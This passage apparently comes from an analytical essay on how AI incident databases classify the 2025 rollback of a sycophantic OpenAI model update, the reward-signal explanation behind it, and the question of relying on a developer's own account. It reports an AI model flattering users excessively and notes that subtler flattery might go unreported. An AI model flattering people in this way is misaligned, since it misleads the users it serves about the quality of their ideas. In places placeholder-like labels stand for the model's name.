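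The precedents also show that the database can include a disposition, provided that an editor is willing to treat a change of metric or model version as the event. Tendencies that grow slowly are harder to include. Sidhu and colleagues quote AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which begins with "a sudden known or unknown event". The April update was sudden enough, but there was no comparable moment when the public noticed GG's sycophancy.

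Flattery is also likely to be reported less often than most faults. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which then become known only if the people affected report them. But people often enjoy flattery, as OpenAI's A/B tests showed, so they have little reason to complain. HH drew attention because its flattery was so excessive that users found it ridiculous. Slightly more skilful flattery would probably have led to fewer screenshots and no rollback.

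### Relying on the developer's account

Coders can justifiably leave out the technical cause of most incidents because the developer never disclosed it. But OpenAI published its explanation within a week of starting the rollback. Any entry written after 2 May 2025 could have used it, so lack of information cannot explain why the codes don't include a training cause.

A coder might reply that an independent record should not adopt a company's account of its own failure as evidence. OpenAI chose what to disclose, hedged most of it and let nobody check it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked, among other things, how the update had scored on OpenAI's own measures and who had approved it, and neither question has a public answer. A company may also prefer to blame missed tests rather than a training method that keeps producing sycophantic models. The *Times* found this kind of omission when employees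 described GG.

This is a good reason to label the source of the explanation but a weaker reason to leave the explanation out, because a coder who chooses "AI" as the entity also takes a position on the cause, one more favourable to the company. Coders also apply the rule inconsistently. They coded Grok's "white genocide" replies as human and intentional, which matches xAI's account of an unauthorised edit, but nobody outside the company has verified that account either.

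OpenAI's admissions that it had no sycophancy test and had overruled its testers deserve more trust than its claim about the reward signals. The company gained little from these admissions, and employees told the *Times* much the same. The reward-signal claim is plausible but rests mostly on OpenAI's own analysis.

GMF's "known" and "potential" labels can record this difference, and the AI Incident Database uses "alleged" for harms and for the companies involved. The MIT fields have no equivalent. A coder could use GMF to mark the missing test as known and the reward change as potential, citing OpenAI's post for both. If OpenAI later published a comparison of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal, the coder could change the second label to known or remove it.
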